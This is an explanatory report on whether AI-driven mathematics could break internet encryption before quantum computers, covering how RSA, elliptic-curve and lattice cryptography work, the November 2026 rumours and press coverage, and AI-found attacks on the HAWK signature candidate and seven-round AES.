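# Could AI break internet encryption before quantum computers do? The Wall Street Journal's November 2026 report and the evidence

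## How internet encryption works and what it would mean to break it

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone who holds the right key, a secret number, can read it. Internet traffic crosses cables, routers and wireless networks that belong to strangers, who can copy what passes through, but encryption makes those copies unreadable without the key. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says in *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that "almost all connections these days are encrypted in some form".

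Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat encryption without having the key. For thirty years the best-known danger to the internet's encryption has been the quantum computer, a machine that would use quantum physics to solve a few kinds of problem far faster than any classical (ordinary) computer. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that artificial intelligence could threaten internet encryption well before quantum computers can break it. How plausible that is depends on the small number of mathematical problems that the encryption relies on, which nobody knows how to solve quickly.

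### A connection to a bank

Internet connections combine two types of encryption. In symmetric encryption, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. The usual symmetric cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks using a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It is fast enough to protect a video stream without a noticeable delay. But both sides need the same key, and symmetric encryption alone gives them no private way to share it when a browser first contacts a bank's website.

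Public-key encryption solves that problem. Anyone can lock a message with a published key, and only the holder of a matching secret key can unlock it. The arithmetic is slow, so browsers use public-key methods only at the start of a connection, in an exchange that the TLS protocol (the one behind "https" addresses) lays down:

1. The browser and the bank's server send each other some public values, from which both compute the same secret number. An eavesdropper who copies every message still cannot compute it.
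2. The server sends a certificate, in which a company that the browser already trusts vouches that a certain public key belongs to the bank's web address.
3. The server signs the exchange with its own secret key. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of the secret key can make but that anyone can check, so the browser now knows it has reached the bank and not an impostor.
4. Both sides turn the shared number into AES keys, and the password, the balance and everything else travel under AES.

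An attacker who defeats the method in the first step can read the traffic without breaking AES, because that step produces the AES keys. An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as the bank.

### RSA with small numbers

The best-known public-key system is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977. In *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, Bryan (2026) demonstrates it with the primes 61 and 53, a common textbook pair. The owner of the key follows four steps.

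- Multiply the primes: n = 61 × 53 = 3233.
- Subtract one from each prime and multiply again: 60 × 52 = 3120.
- Pick a number that shares no factor with 3120, here e = 17.
- Find the number d for which 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3120. Here d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1.

The owner publishes 3233 and 17 and keeps 2753 secret. To send the owner the message 65, anyone can raise 65 to the 17th power, divide by 3233 and keep the remainder, 2790. The owner raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and gets the remainder 65. To sign a message, the owner does the same calculation on it with the secret 2753, and anyone can check the result with the public 17.

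An eavesdropper knows 3233, 17 and 2790, but not the secret key, 2753, which was calculated from 3120, which in turn came from the two primes. Trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) finds 53 at the sixteenth attempt. The eavesdropper then has 61 as well, works out 3120, and gets 2753 by a procedure that Euclid described. Anyone who can factor n can therefore calculate the secret key. Real RSA keys are protected by the size of n, which is commonly 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Trial division would make no visible progress on a number that large in the sun's remaining lifetime.

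The other main system relies on elliptic curves. A curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third, and everyone starts from the same published point. The browser picks a secret number a, adds the starting point to itself a times, and sends the result. The bank does the same with its own secret number b. Each side then adds the point it received to itself as many times as its own secret number, and both get the same point, which is the starting point added to itself a × b times. Shortcuts make this quick even when a has 77 digits. Working out a from the point the browser sent is so hard that 256-bit keys provide security for which RSA needs thousands of bits. Most current TLS connections use elliptic curves to agree on keys, and either RSA or elliptic curves for signatures.

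### Hard as far as anyone knows

Nobody has proved that a classical computer can't factor large numbers quickly. The case for RSA is that many able people have looked for a fast method and none has published one good enough to break it. Nobody has even proved that an attacker must factor n, and there might be another way to read the messages. Bryan stresses this lack of proof and cites a 2002 discovery as a precedent. That August, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast test that determines with certainty whether a number is prime, solving a problem that had been open since ancient Greece.

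The 2002 result is a weaker precedent than it looks, because computers had been testing primes quickly since the 1970s. Those earlier methods had a tiny chance of error, which the 2002 result removed, and RSA needed them from the beginning to make its keys. No similarly fast method for factoring on conventional computers is publicly known, even one with a small chance of error.

A more recent and more relevant case came on 26 October 2026, when the AI company OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely held assumption was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a standard logic puzzle must grow exponentially with n, the number of true-or-false switches in the puzzle. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition on a list. Internet encryption does not depend directly on the hypothesis, but computer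 scientists had based many results on it before it was shown to be false.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A proposed factorization can be checked with one multiplication, so a proof that P equals NP would mean that a factoring method exists that is fast in theory, though possibly not in practice. A proof that P does not equal NP would not establish that RSA is secure, because factoring could still be easy.

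### What counts as a break

Cryptographers express the work an attack requires as 2^k operations. Adding one to k doubles the work. A 128-bit AES key has 2^128 possible values, so trying them all takes about 2^128 operations. The table shows how long a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need, counting each key tried as one operation.

| Operations | Time at 10^18 a second |
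|---|---|
| 2^64 | 18 seconds |
| 2^80 | 2 weeks |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^112 | 165 million years |
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years |

By the usual estimate, the best public factoring methods need around 2^112 operations to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. That is far fewer than trial division needs, but still too many to carry out in practice.

A theoretical attack beats the best previously known method or the security the designers claimed. Suppose someone finds a way to recover a 128-bit AES key in 2^126 operations. Cryptographers would publish that as a break, but the machine in the table would still need almost 3 trillion years to carry it out. A practical attack is one that somebody can carry out against a deployed system with the hardware and time available to them.

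Some theoretical results are even further from practice because they are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the work grows as the input grows. Their advantage may appear only at enormous sizes. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses the refutation's own parameters to calculate that the better of the new method's two versions simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Computer scientists call such a method a galactic algorithm.

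The same word appears in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The statement concerns an attack that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026. The panel estimates that running the attack on even the smallest versions of the systems it targets would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer.

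Theoretical attacks still deserve attention, because people improve them. The usual example is SHA-1, a standard method for computing short fingerprints of files. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint in about 2^69 operations, when it was supposed to take 2^80. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first such pair, two different PDF files, in 2017. Users of SHA-1 had twelve years of warning, and many had still not replaced it. Many other theoretical attacks never become practical. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports no public record, as of 5 December 2026, of anyone breaking the encryption that people use now in practice.

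### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would make the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography easy to solve, but the machine needed to run it does not exist yet. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever*, those problems would take a classical computer billions of years.

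Shor's method breaks RSA by finding the length of a cycle. Take a small number and multiply by it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder on division by n. The remainders eventually repeat, and a little more arithmetic turns the length of the cycle into the factors of n. With a 617-digit n, the cycle is too long for any classical computer to step through. A quantum computer could process a vast number of these powers in one combined state and use interference, the way waves cancel or reinforce each other, to reveal the cycle's length. The method exploits a similar cycle in elliptic-curve encryption. Longer keys would not help much, because the work the method requires grows only modestly with key length.

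AES has no such cycle for Shor's algorithm to find. Lov Grover's general quantum search method, published in 1996, cuts a search through 2^k keys to about 2^(k/2) steps. In theory, that means about 2^64 steps for a 128-bit key. The table's 18 seconds does not apply, because the steps have to run largely one after another on hardware much slower per step than a classical chip. A 256-bit key would take about 2^128 steps even in theory. ABI Research's *U.S. NIST Publishes First Batch of PQC Standards* accordingly lists AES among the older standards that the field regards as safe against quantum computers, so only the public-key part needs replacing.

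### Lattices and the standards of 2024

The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography. They run on classical computers and are designed to withstand attacks from quantum computers as well as classical ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for them in 2016. It received 82 candidates and selected four for standardization after three rounds of analysis, according to its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024). NIST published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices.

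A lattice is a regular grid of points. You can make a two-dimensional one by starting at the centre of a sheet of graph paper and taking two steps, forwards or backwards, as often as you like. One step goes 2 squares right and 1 up, and the other goes 1 left and 2 up. The points you can reach form a tilted square grid. Two other steps, one going 9 right and 17 up and the other 5 right and 10 up, reach exactly the same points. But these steps are long and point in almost the same direction, so someone who has only these two can't easily tell where the nearest grid points lie. To get back the first short step, they have to take the 9-and-17 step three times forwards and the 5-and-10 step five times backwards.

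In two dimensions, anyone can find that combination by trial and error, and mathematicians have had a fast method since the eighteenth century. In hundreds of dimensions, no fast method is known for either classical or quantum computers. A lattice system can publish something like the long steps and keep something like the short ones as the secret key.

ML-KEM uses another form of the problem. Its public key amounts to a list of equations in 512, 768 or 1,024 unknowns, depending on the version, with a small random error in each answer. School algebra could solve the equations if not for the errors, which turn the task into finding the lattice point closest to a given point slightly off the lattice. The arithmetic also wraps around at 3,329, like a clock with that many hours, so the errors spread through the calculation as soon as anyone combines equations.

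These are structured lattices. In an unstructured lattice, every number in the description is independent of the rest. ML-KEM builds its description from blocks of 256 rows by 256 columns in which the first row determines all the others by shifting, so 256 numbers specify all 65,536 in a block. This structure makes keys smaller. A public key in the middle version of ML-KEM takes 1,184 bytes, while one in the comparable version of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, takes 15,632.

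The drawback is a pattern that an attacker might exploit. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore this pattern and treat a structured lattice as unstructured. So the extra symmetry has not made practical attacks easier so far, but that may not last, which is a concern for both standards.

Accounts of how widely post-quantum encryption is used seem to conflict. According to Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, most encrypted services still rely on RSA or elliptic curves. Ryan, who writes for the security firm Trail of Bits, finds ML-KEM in most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, and in Signal's and Apple's messaging systems. Both can be right, because browsers that use ML-KEM generally combine it with an elliptic curve (hybrid encryption), and the signatures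 that prove a website's identity are still almost all of the older types.

### Bugs and stolen keys

Most real-world encryption failures have had nothing to do with factoring or lattices. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, showed that tiny differences in how long TLS software took to check a message could leak its contents. The underlying cipher was sound, and the fix was to change the software. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL library disclosed in 2014, let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Someone who steals a secret key does not need cryptanalysis. NIST warns that following the ML-KEM standard does not make a particular piece of software secure, and that users have to guard the secret values.

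A flaw in the mathematics, the type of failure the Journal's report was about, is rarer and much worse. Programmers can patch a bug, and a bank can replace a leaked key. But if someone finds a fast way to factor large numbers, every RSA key of ordinary size becomes insecure at once, even in correct software, and a new RSA key is no better than the old one. Owners would then have to switch to a different algorithm. Systems vary a lot in how easily this can be done, a quality known as crypto-agility.

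### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker with access to a cable can record a whole connection, including the opening exchange and the AES traffic that follows. If someone finds a way to defeat the key agreement ten years later, the attacker can apply it to the recorded exchange, recover the AES keys and read the traffic. This strategy is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Because of it, a future break, whether from a quantum computer or new mathematics, already matters for any information that must stay secret for years.

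US agencies have warned for years that attackers could target sensitive information now and decrypt it with future quantum computers. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), a press release from the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies, gave this warning and said the damage would be worst for secrets that must be kept for a long time. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's statement, made by December 2026, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Medical records, the names of informants and weapons designs are more useful targets for such collection than a card number that expires in three years.

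Signatures are different because a forger needs a working method while the key is still in use. Forging a bank's signature in 2036 does nothing to a connection that ended in 2026. Ryan says this is why ML-KEM has spread so much faster than ML-DSA. But some signature keys stay in use for decades, such as those built into equipment at the factory to check software updates. A bank that switches to ML-KEM today protects its connections from now on, but it can't protect traffic that someone copied last year, which stays encrypted under the old system.

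## What The Wall Street Journal reported, and the rumours of November 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 the claim that AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics show it could threaten internet encryption, and that this could happen well before quantum computers are ready to do the same. The first part is an inference and the second is a forecast. The inference could be right and the forecast wrong, for instance if AI doesn't find a fast factoring method until 2060 and quantum computers are ready before then.

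On 2 December the Journal published another story, "NSA, Tech Giants Urge Immediate Action Over Encryption Threat", which is easy to confuse with the first. According to the extracts in Parekh's *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (2026), this story reported that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems. On 3 December, security experts repeated the "before quantum" claim in Alspach's *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (2026), but they were inferring it from the disclosure.

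The public did not know of the disclosure in November. People knew only of some weaknesses that AI had found in candidate and cut-down ciphers, the mathematics that AI companies had published, and rumours about what the companies had kept back. Pimpale (2026) had already argued in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it.

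### Eleven weeks of mathematics

By Parekh's count, the results came over about eleven weeks, starting with OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about how fluids flow. On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once and credited them all to an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were concerned about what further advances might reveal.

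None of the October papers was about cryptography. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, put the total at 376 papers and called the subject "conspicuous by its absence". He also passed on a report that AI companies had discreetly begun testing whether their newest models could break important protocols, and asked why anyone who could do that would say so. He compared the situation to the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain had decoded the telegram but could not use it openly without revealing to the Germans that their code had been broken, so British intelligence made the text look like a leak from the Mexican telegraph company.

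The lack of codebreaking papers in the October list is poor evidence either way, because a company would publish none if it had found nothing and might publish none if it had found something serious.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. RSA builds its keys from primes, but the proof does not weaken it. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true and had worked out much of what follows from it. Anyone with an attack that depended on it could already have run the attack, and a proof would not have changed whether it worked.

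Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP differs from VNP. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed the question of whether they differ in 1979. It concerns two formulas that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a square grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger grid, both formulas use every possible product of one number from each row, with no column used twice. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

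A grid with 20 rows gives 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate it with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent, and the best methods take roughly 2^n steps for n rows. Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

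Both companies proved him right. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the details in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's version, the stronger of the two, shows that computing the permanent of a grid with n rows takes at least n^(c × ∛(ln n)) steps, where c is a constant. The exponent grows slowly, though it eventually passes any fixed number. If c were 1, it would reach 2 at about 3,000 rows and 3 at about 530 billion rows. Reading the grid already takes n^2 steps, so at 3,000 rows the theorem would add nothing. The theorem settles a question that had been open for 47 years, but it doesn't guarantee that the permanent is hard to compute at any size people use.

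### Aaronson's post of 25 November

On the evening of 24 November, while Aaronson was hosting a dinner, OpenAI posted a proof that multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. It then posted another proof, on the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote mostly about the mathematics and asked readers not to let the cryptography overshadow it.

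In three short paragraphs about codes, he predicted that AI would find surprising new algorithms and that some would break cryptographic systems now in use. Because people had been "hounding" him, he added that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI labs had one or more undisclosed "bombshells" in that area. He was much less confident about what the bombshells were. He had not seen details or heard directly from anyone at a lab, and he feared that the claims had been garbled as people passed them on. He told readers who were mainly worried about their Bitcoin to look elsewhere for rumours about ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature method that protects it.

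The post does not mention factoring, RSA or any lab having broken a system in use. But the prediction about deployed systems comes just before the sentence about bombshells, and someone reading quickly could easily connect the two. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk was a misreading of these two statements.

### How the rumour became one about factoring

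The factoring rumour predated the post. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker of the evidence, traces it from speculation in October through anonymous posts in November to Aaronson, whose reputation lent it credibility. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that rumours had built for two weeks by the end of November, including false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA.

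Accounts of his position differed within hours. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) appeared on the day of the post and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed a fast factoring method. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported Aaronson as saying that one of the two labs may have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on classical computers, which would be the most important codebreaking result in history. That claim does not appear in his post.

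BigGo Finance also offered an explanation for the rumours. Google Research had published six AI-generated papers on the number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large numbers. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-security firm Ledger, pointed out that the papers only proved how long the existing method takes, without the unproven assumptions that earlier estimates needed. They did not make the method faster. "AI has proved something about factoring" could have become "AI can factor" as people repeated it, but nobody has shown that this happened.

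Aaronson tried to correct the record on 27 November with *Every call* (2026), a comic dialogue between himself and a financial journalist. In it he says he now has specific information that the labs will soon release a major theoretical result that poses no imminent danger to any system in use. He also says he has heard many rumours of breaks that would be dangerous if real, but has no specific information about them. The journalist then asks whether the proof about VP and "VPN" breaks cryptography, and which cryptocurrencies to sell.

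According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), people speculated through the following weekend that factoring might be far easier than previously thought, and Elon Musk commented on the speculation.

The announcement came on 30 November. Charles Hoskinson, a blockchain entrepreneur who knew of the result in advance, had posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it without revealing it early. Someone else used two AI models to guess titles until one matched the fingerprint. The paper was from Anthropic and described a quantum attack on lattice problems, which has no bearing on RSA. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) identified it as the result he had meant and repeated that he had no specific information about any imminent danger.

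He also defended himself against the Financial Times, which had called his post "very annoying", and others who had accused him of rumour-mongering, saying he had only answered questions as honestly as he could. The record mostly supports him, because the labs did have an unpublished result and the NSA has since confirmed that they had others. But he used the words "virtually certain" and "bombshells" in a post about something whose details he did not know, and people were always going to repeat those words more than his caveats.

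### The press and the Bank of England

A *Nature* headline on 26 November used the word "bombshell" and asked whether AI had "just cracked Internet encryption". On 28 November the Guardian reported that AI companies had undisclosed discoveries that could undermine the security of banks and governments within months. ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* (2026), an Israeli summary of the Guardian's report, names Aaronson as a leading source. It also reports a mathematician's suggestion that everyone may be keeping quiet because the consequences would be so large. Aaronson had said the day before that the result he knew about did not threaten anything in use.

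Axios covered the story the same day in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). The article also quoted his "virtually certain", but added that nobody had yet shown publicly that AI could break any widely used modern encryption. The respected outlets that carried the story were largely repeating one man, who relied on unnamed sources, though readers might have taken their reports for separate confirmations.

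On 26 November, Basu and Sabin report, the Bank of England said that advances in AI and quantum computing could jeopardize the cryptography that protects critical financial systems. The warning appeared in the Bank's Financial Stability Report, which it could hardly have rewritten overnight because of a blog post, so it probably reached its concern independently of Aaronson. The Bank was warning about what could happen and did not identify a broken system.

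On 3 December, after the lattice result had come out, *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, still based the concern about encryption on AI's success with high-level mathematics.

### What a proof about P and NP would do

Much of the coverage focused on P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin use the example of Sudoku, where filling in a puzzle can take an hour but checking a finished one takes seconds. A proposed key to a cipher is usually quick to check, because the attacker can try it and see whether the decrypted message makes sense.

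A proof that P equals NP would therefore mean that fast attacks exist on nearly all encryption. But "fast" here only means polynomial, which covers a huge range. A 2,048-bit RSA key has 2^11 bits, so a polynomial attack that takes the cube of the key length needs 2^33 operations, a few seconds on a laptop. One that takes the tenth power needs 2^110, about as many as the best public methods already need. One that takes the twentieth power needs 2^220, so an attacker would do better to use the existing methods.

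A proof that P equals NP might not supply a new method. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs every possible program in turn, giving each a share of the time, and checks their outputs. If P equals NP, this procedure is already a polynomial-time attack on RSA, but it is useless because the right program might be the 2^1000th on the list. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that after such a proof almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

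Most experts expect the opposite, that P differs from NP. Aaronson had been 97% confident of this. He lowered his confidence to 95% after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the VP proofs led him to raise it to 96%.

A proof that P differs from NP would not break any encryption, because it would show that certain problems are hard without giving attackers a method for solving them. It would not make anyone safe either. In Aaronson's dialogue, he starts to explain this with a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, but the caller cuts him off. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, any of which might be ours.

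| World | What is true there | What encryption is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or close enough | None that relies on hard problems |
| Heuristica | The hardest cases are hard, but typical ones are easy | None that relies on hard problems |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but nobody can make a hard problem along with its answer | None that relies on hard problems |
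| Minicrypt | People can make hard problems along with their answers | Symmetric encryption and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption also works | Both symmetric and public-key encryption |

Proving that P differs from NP would rule out the strict form of Algorithmica and leave the other four worlds possible. Encryption needs a problem that is hard for randomly chosen keys, but the usual P versus NP question is only about the worst cases. Even in Cryptomania, a particular system such as RSA can be broken while others remain secure.

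### From mathematics to codebreaking

None of the autumn's famous theorems was an attack on encryption, and a proof about P and NP probably would not be one either. The case for the Journal's inference has to be less direct. People trust RSA because many able people have tried and failed to find a fast factoring method. That failure is evidence about the limits of human mathematicians, and within a few weeks AI had solved problems that they had been unable to solve for decades. If Valiant's question could remain open through 47 years of expert effort and then be answered twice in one day, 49 years without a public break of RSA is less reassuring than it used to be.

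Two expert beliefs about how hard problems are also turned out to be wrong that autumn. Aaronson recalls that many specialists firmly believed the exponent for multiplying grids was 2, but it is 2.25. Specialists also widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. The belief that factoring is hard is likewise an expert opinion about difficulty. But multiplying grids turned out to be harder than specialists thought, which doesn't help an attacker. The refutation of the hypothesis did make a problem easier, but only for inputs too large to fit in the universe.

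AI has shown that it can find new methods as well as prove theorems. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the shortest network connecting a set of points, a problem on which Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years. Aaronson reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model. But the best earlier method was already so close to the limit that the gain is tiny at practical sizes, and codebreaking needs a large gain at one particular size.

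Codebreaking should suit AI well in one respect, because its results are easy to check. Many of the autumn's proofs came with versions that a computer could check line by line, so Aaronson now assumes that the labs' proofs are correct unless he learns otherwise. Factoring is even easier to check, so a model can try thousands of bad ideas against small keys without a human having to read any of them.

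Aaronson also argues from probability that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians completely intact. This is persuasive about the protocols as a group, but not about any particular one. If twenty systems are in use and each has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken is 64%, while the chance for RSA is still 5%. People who heard the argument and thought of their bank were mostly thinking of one or two systems.

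The biggest unknown is whether a fast factoring method exists, because if it doesn't, even better mathematicians can't find one. A search for a faster method can end in a proof that there is none. In October, OpenAI's model found a method for multiplying grids of numbers that takes n^2.25 steps, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

The second half of the Journal's claim depends on a date, and none of this gives one. But AI does change how quickly evidence can build up. If decades of mathematical research now happen in weeks, as Aaronson puts it, a weakness that humans might have found in 2080 could be found next year. By the same reasoning, a year in which the best models attack RSA and fail would be a better reason to trust it than the last few decades of human effort. But that would reassure the public only if the labs published their failures, and in October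 they published nothing on cryptography.

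## Weaknesses AI found in HAWK, reduced AES and McEliece, July and August 2026

Anthropic published two attacks on encryption and signature systems on 28 July 2026, three months before OpenAI's October papers, which left cryptography out. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature system, and the other was a faster attack on a cut-down version of AES, but neither affected a deployed system. Anthropic's post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) credits both to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had earlier found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, whereas the July attacks were on the mathematics.

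### What HAWK was

NIST asked for additional post-quantum signature systems in 2022, and HAWK was one of the candidates. Its signatures take 555 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. It also needs only whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to program safely on small devices.

HAWK uses the simplest lattice, a grid like graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. The public key gives the lengths of some long steps on this grid and the angles between them, and the secret key shows where on the grid those steps go. Recovering the secret key from the public key is a newer problem than those behind ML-KEM, and fewer people have studied it.

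HAWK's designers presented it in December 2022. When NIST moved it into the third round of its review on 14 May 2026, it asked for more analysis of this problem (Saarinen, 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*). By then experts had examined HAWK for two years over two rounds.

In June four researchers published what they thought might be a polynomial-time attack on HAWK, which would have broken it at any key size, but they said they had not tested their assumptions. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, tried to build the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using a few hundred prompts over two days. When he doubled the size of a toy version, a number that governs how often the attack has to start again rose about 360-fold, far more than the roughly eightfold rise the researchers' claim allowed for. AI therefore helped to refute this attack about three weeks before Anthropic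 announced a real attack on HAWK.

### Sixty hours and $100,000

The Anthropic researcher who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked together in a closed environment with mathematical software and a collection of published papers. The researcher mostly helped with project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Anthropic calls the work semi-autonomous, which seems fair. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

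For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a test target, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the new attack's running time as about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same speed per operation, the old attack would have taken about 28,000 years on that server.

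Nobody proposed using HAWK-256 to protect anything. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026), a survey of post-quantum systems, gives the estimates for the two larger versions, which were meant for use.

| Version | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (test target) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 2^26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106 |

A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about 10 million years to break HAWK-512. Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, but this refers to the size of the lattice problem an attacker has to solve. The exponents in the table fall by rather less than half. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but small keys and signatures were the main reason to choose HAWK.

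Anthropic had sent the HAWK team the attack in June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the team confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process on 29 July, the day after the attack became public. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team had meanwhile used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Because two teams using models from rival companies attacked the same scheme at about the same time, the result is hard to attribute to luck or to one unusual model.

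Cong Ling, one of the four researchers who wrote the June paper, told NIST's mailing list on 30 July that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis". His group had also published a method for halving a related lattice problem that spring, which might have led them to a similar attack on HAWK. Saarinen notes that HAWK's own designers knew most of the ingredients of Anthropic's attack. The model contributed by searching the existing literature thoroughly and combining what it found, and it could do the same for any other system with a large literature. RSA and ML-KEM both have large literatures, but far more people have already combined the results in them.

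### Seven rounds of AES

AES scrambles each block of data by repeating the same sequence of steps, called a round. With a 128-bit key, it uses ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds used a technique whose record dated from 2013, and Mythos Preview made that technique 200 to 800 times faster.

The model worked almost alone on reduced AES, but its early runs ended with messages saying that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. The researcher replied that the models needed a good deal of prompting, and the model rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages, none containing any mathematics, which all amounted to telling it to aim higher and not to change the target. The model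 produced the main idea at the end of those three days and finished the attack a few days later, after writing about a billion tokens (word fragments). This project also cost about $100,000.

The attack requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which means that the attacker has to pick that many blocks of data and get the victim to encrypt them all with the same secret key. Each block is 16 bytes, so the total is 2^109 bytes. At 100 gigabits a second, the speed of a fast data-centre connection, the victim would need about 1.6 million billion years to send the data, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. The TLS standard also limits how much data one AES key may protect, to roughly 400 billion bytes in the most common mode.

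Even an attacker who got all this would still have to do work equal to about 2^89 encryptions, and would recover only the key to a seven-round cipher that nobody uses. The result is some evidence of AI's ability to improve on expert work, but it has hardly any bearing on the safety of AES, because an 800-fold speed-up takes less than 10 off the exponent and the attack doesn't cover the full cipher's other three rounds.

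The AES attack is also harder to verify than the HAWK attack, which anyone can check by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but nobody can run it, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the argument was right.

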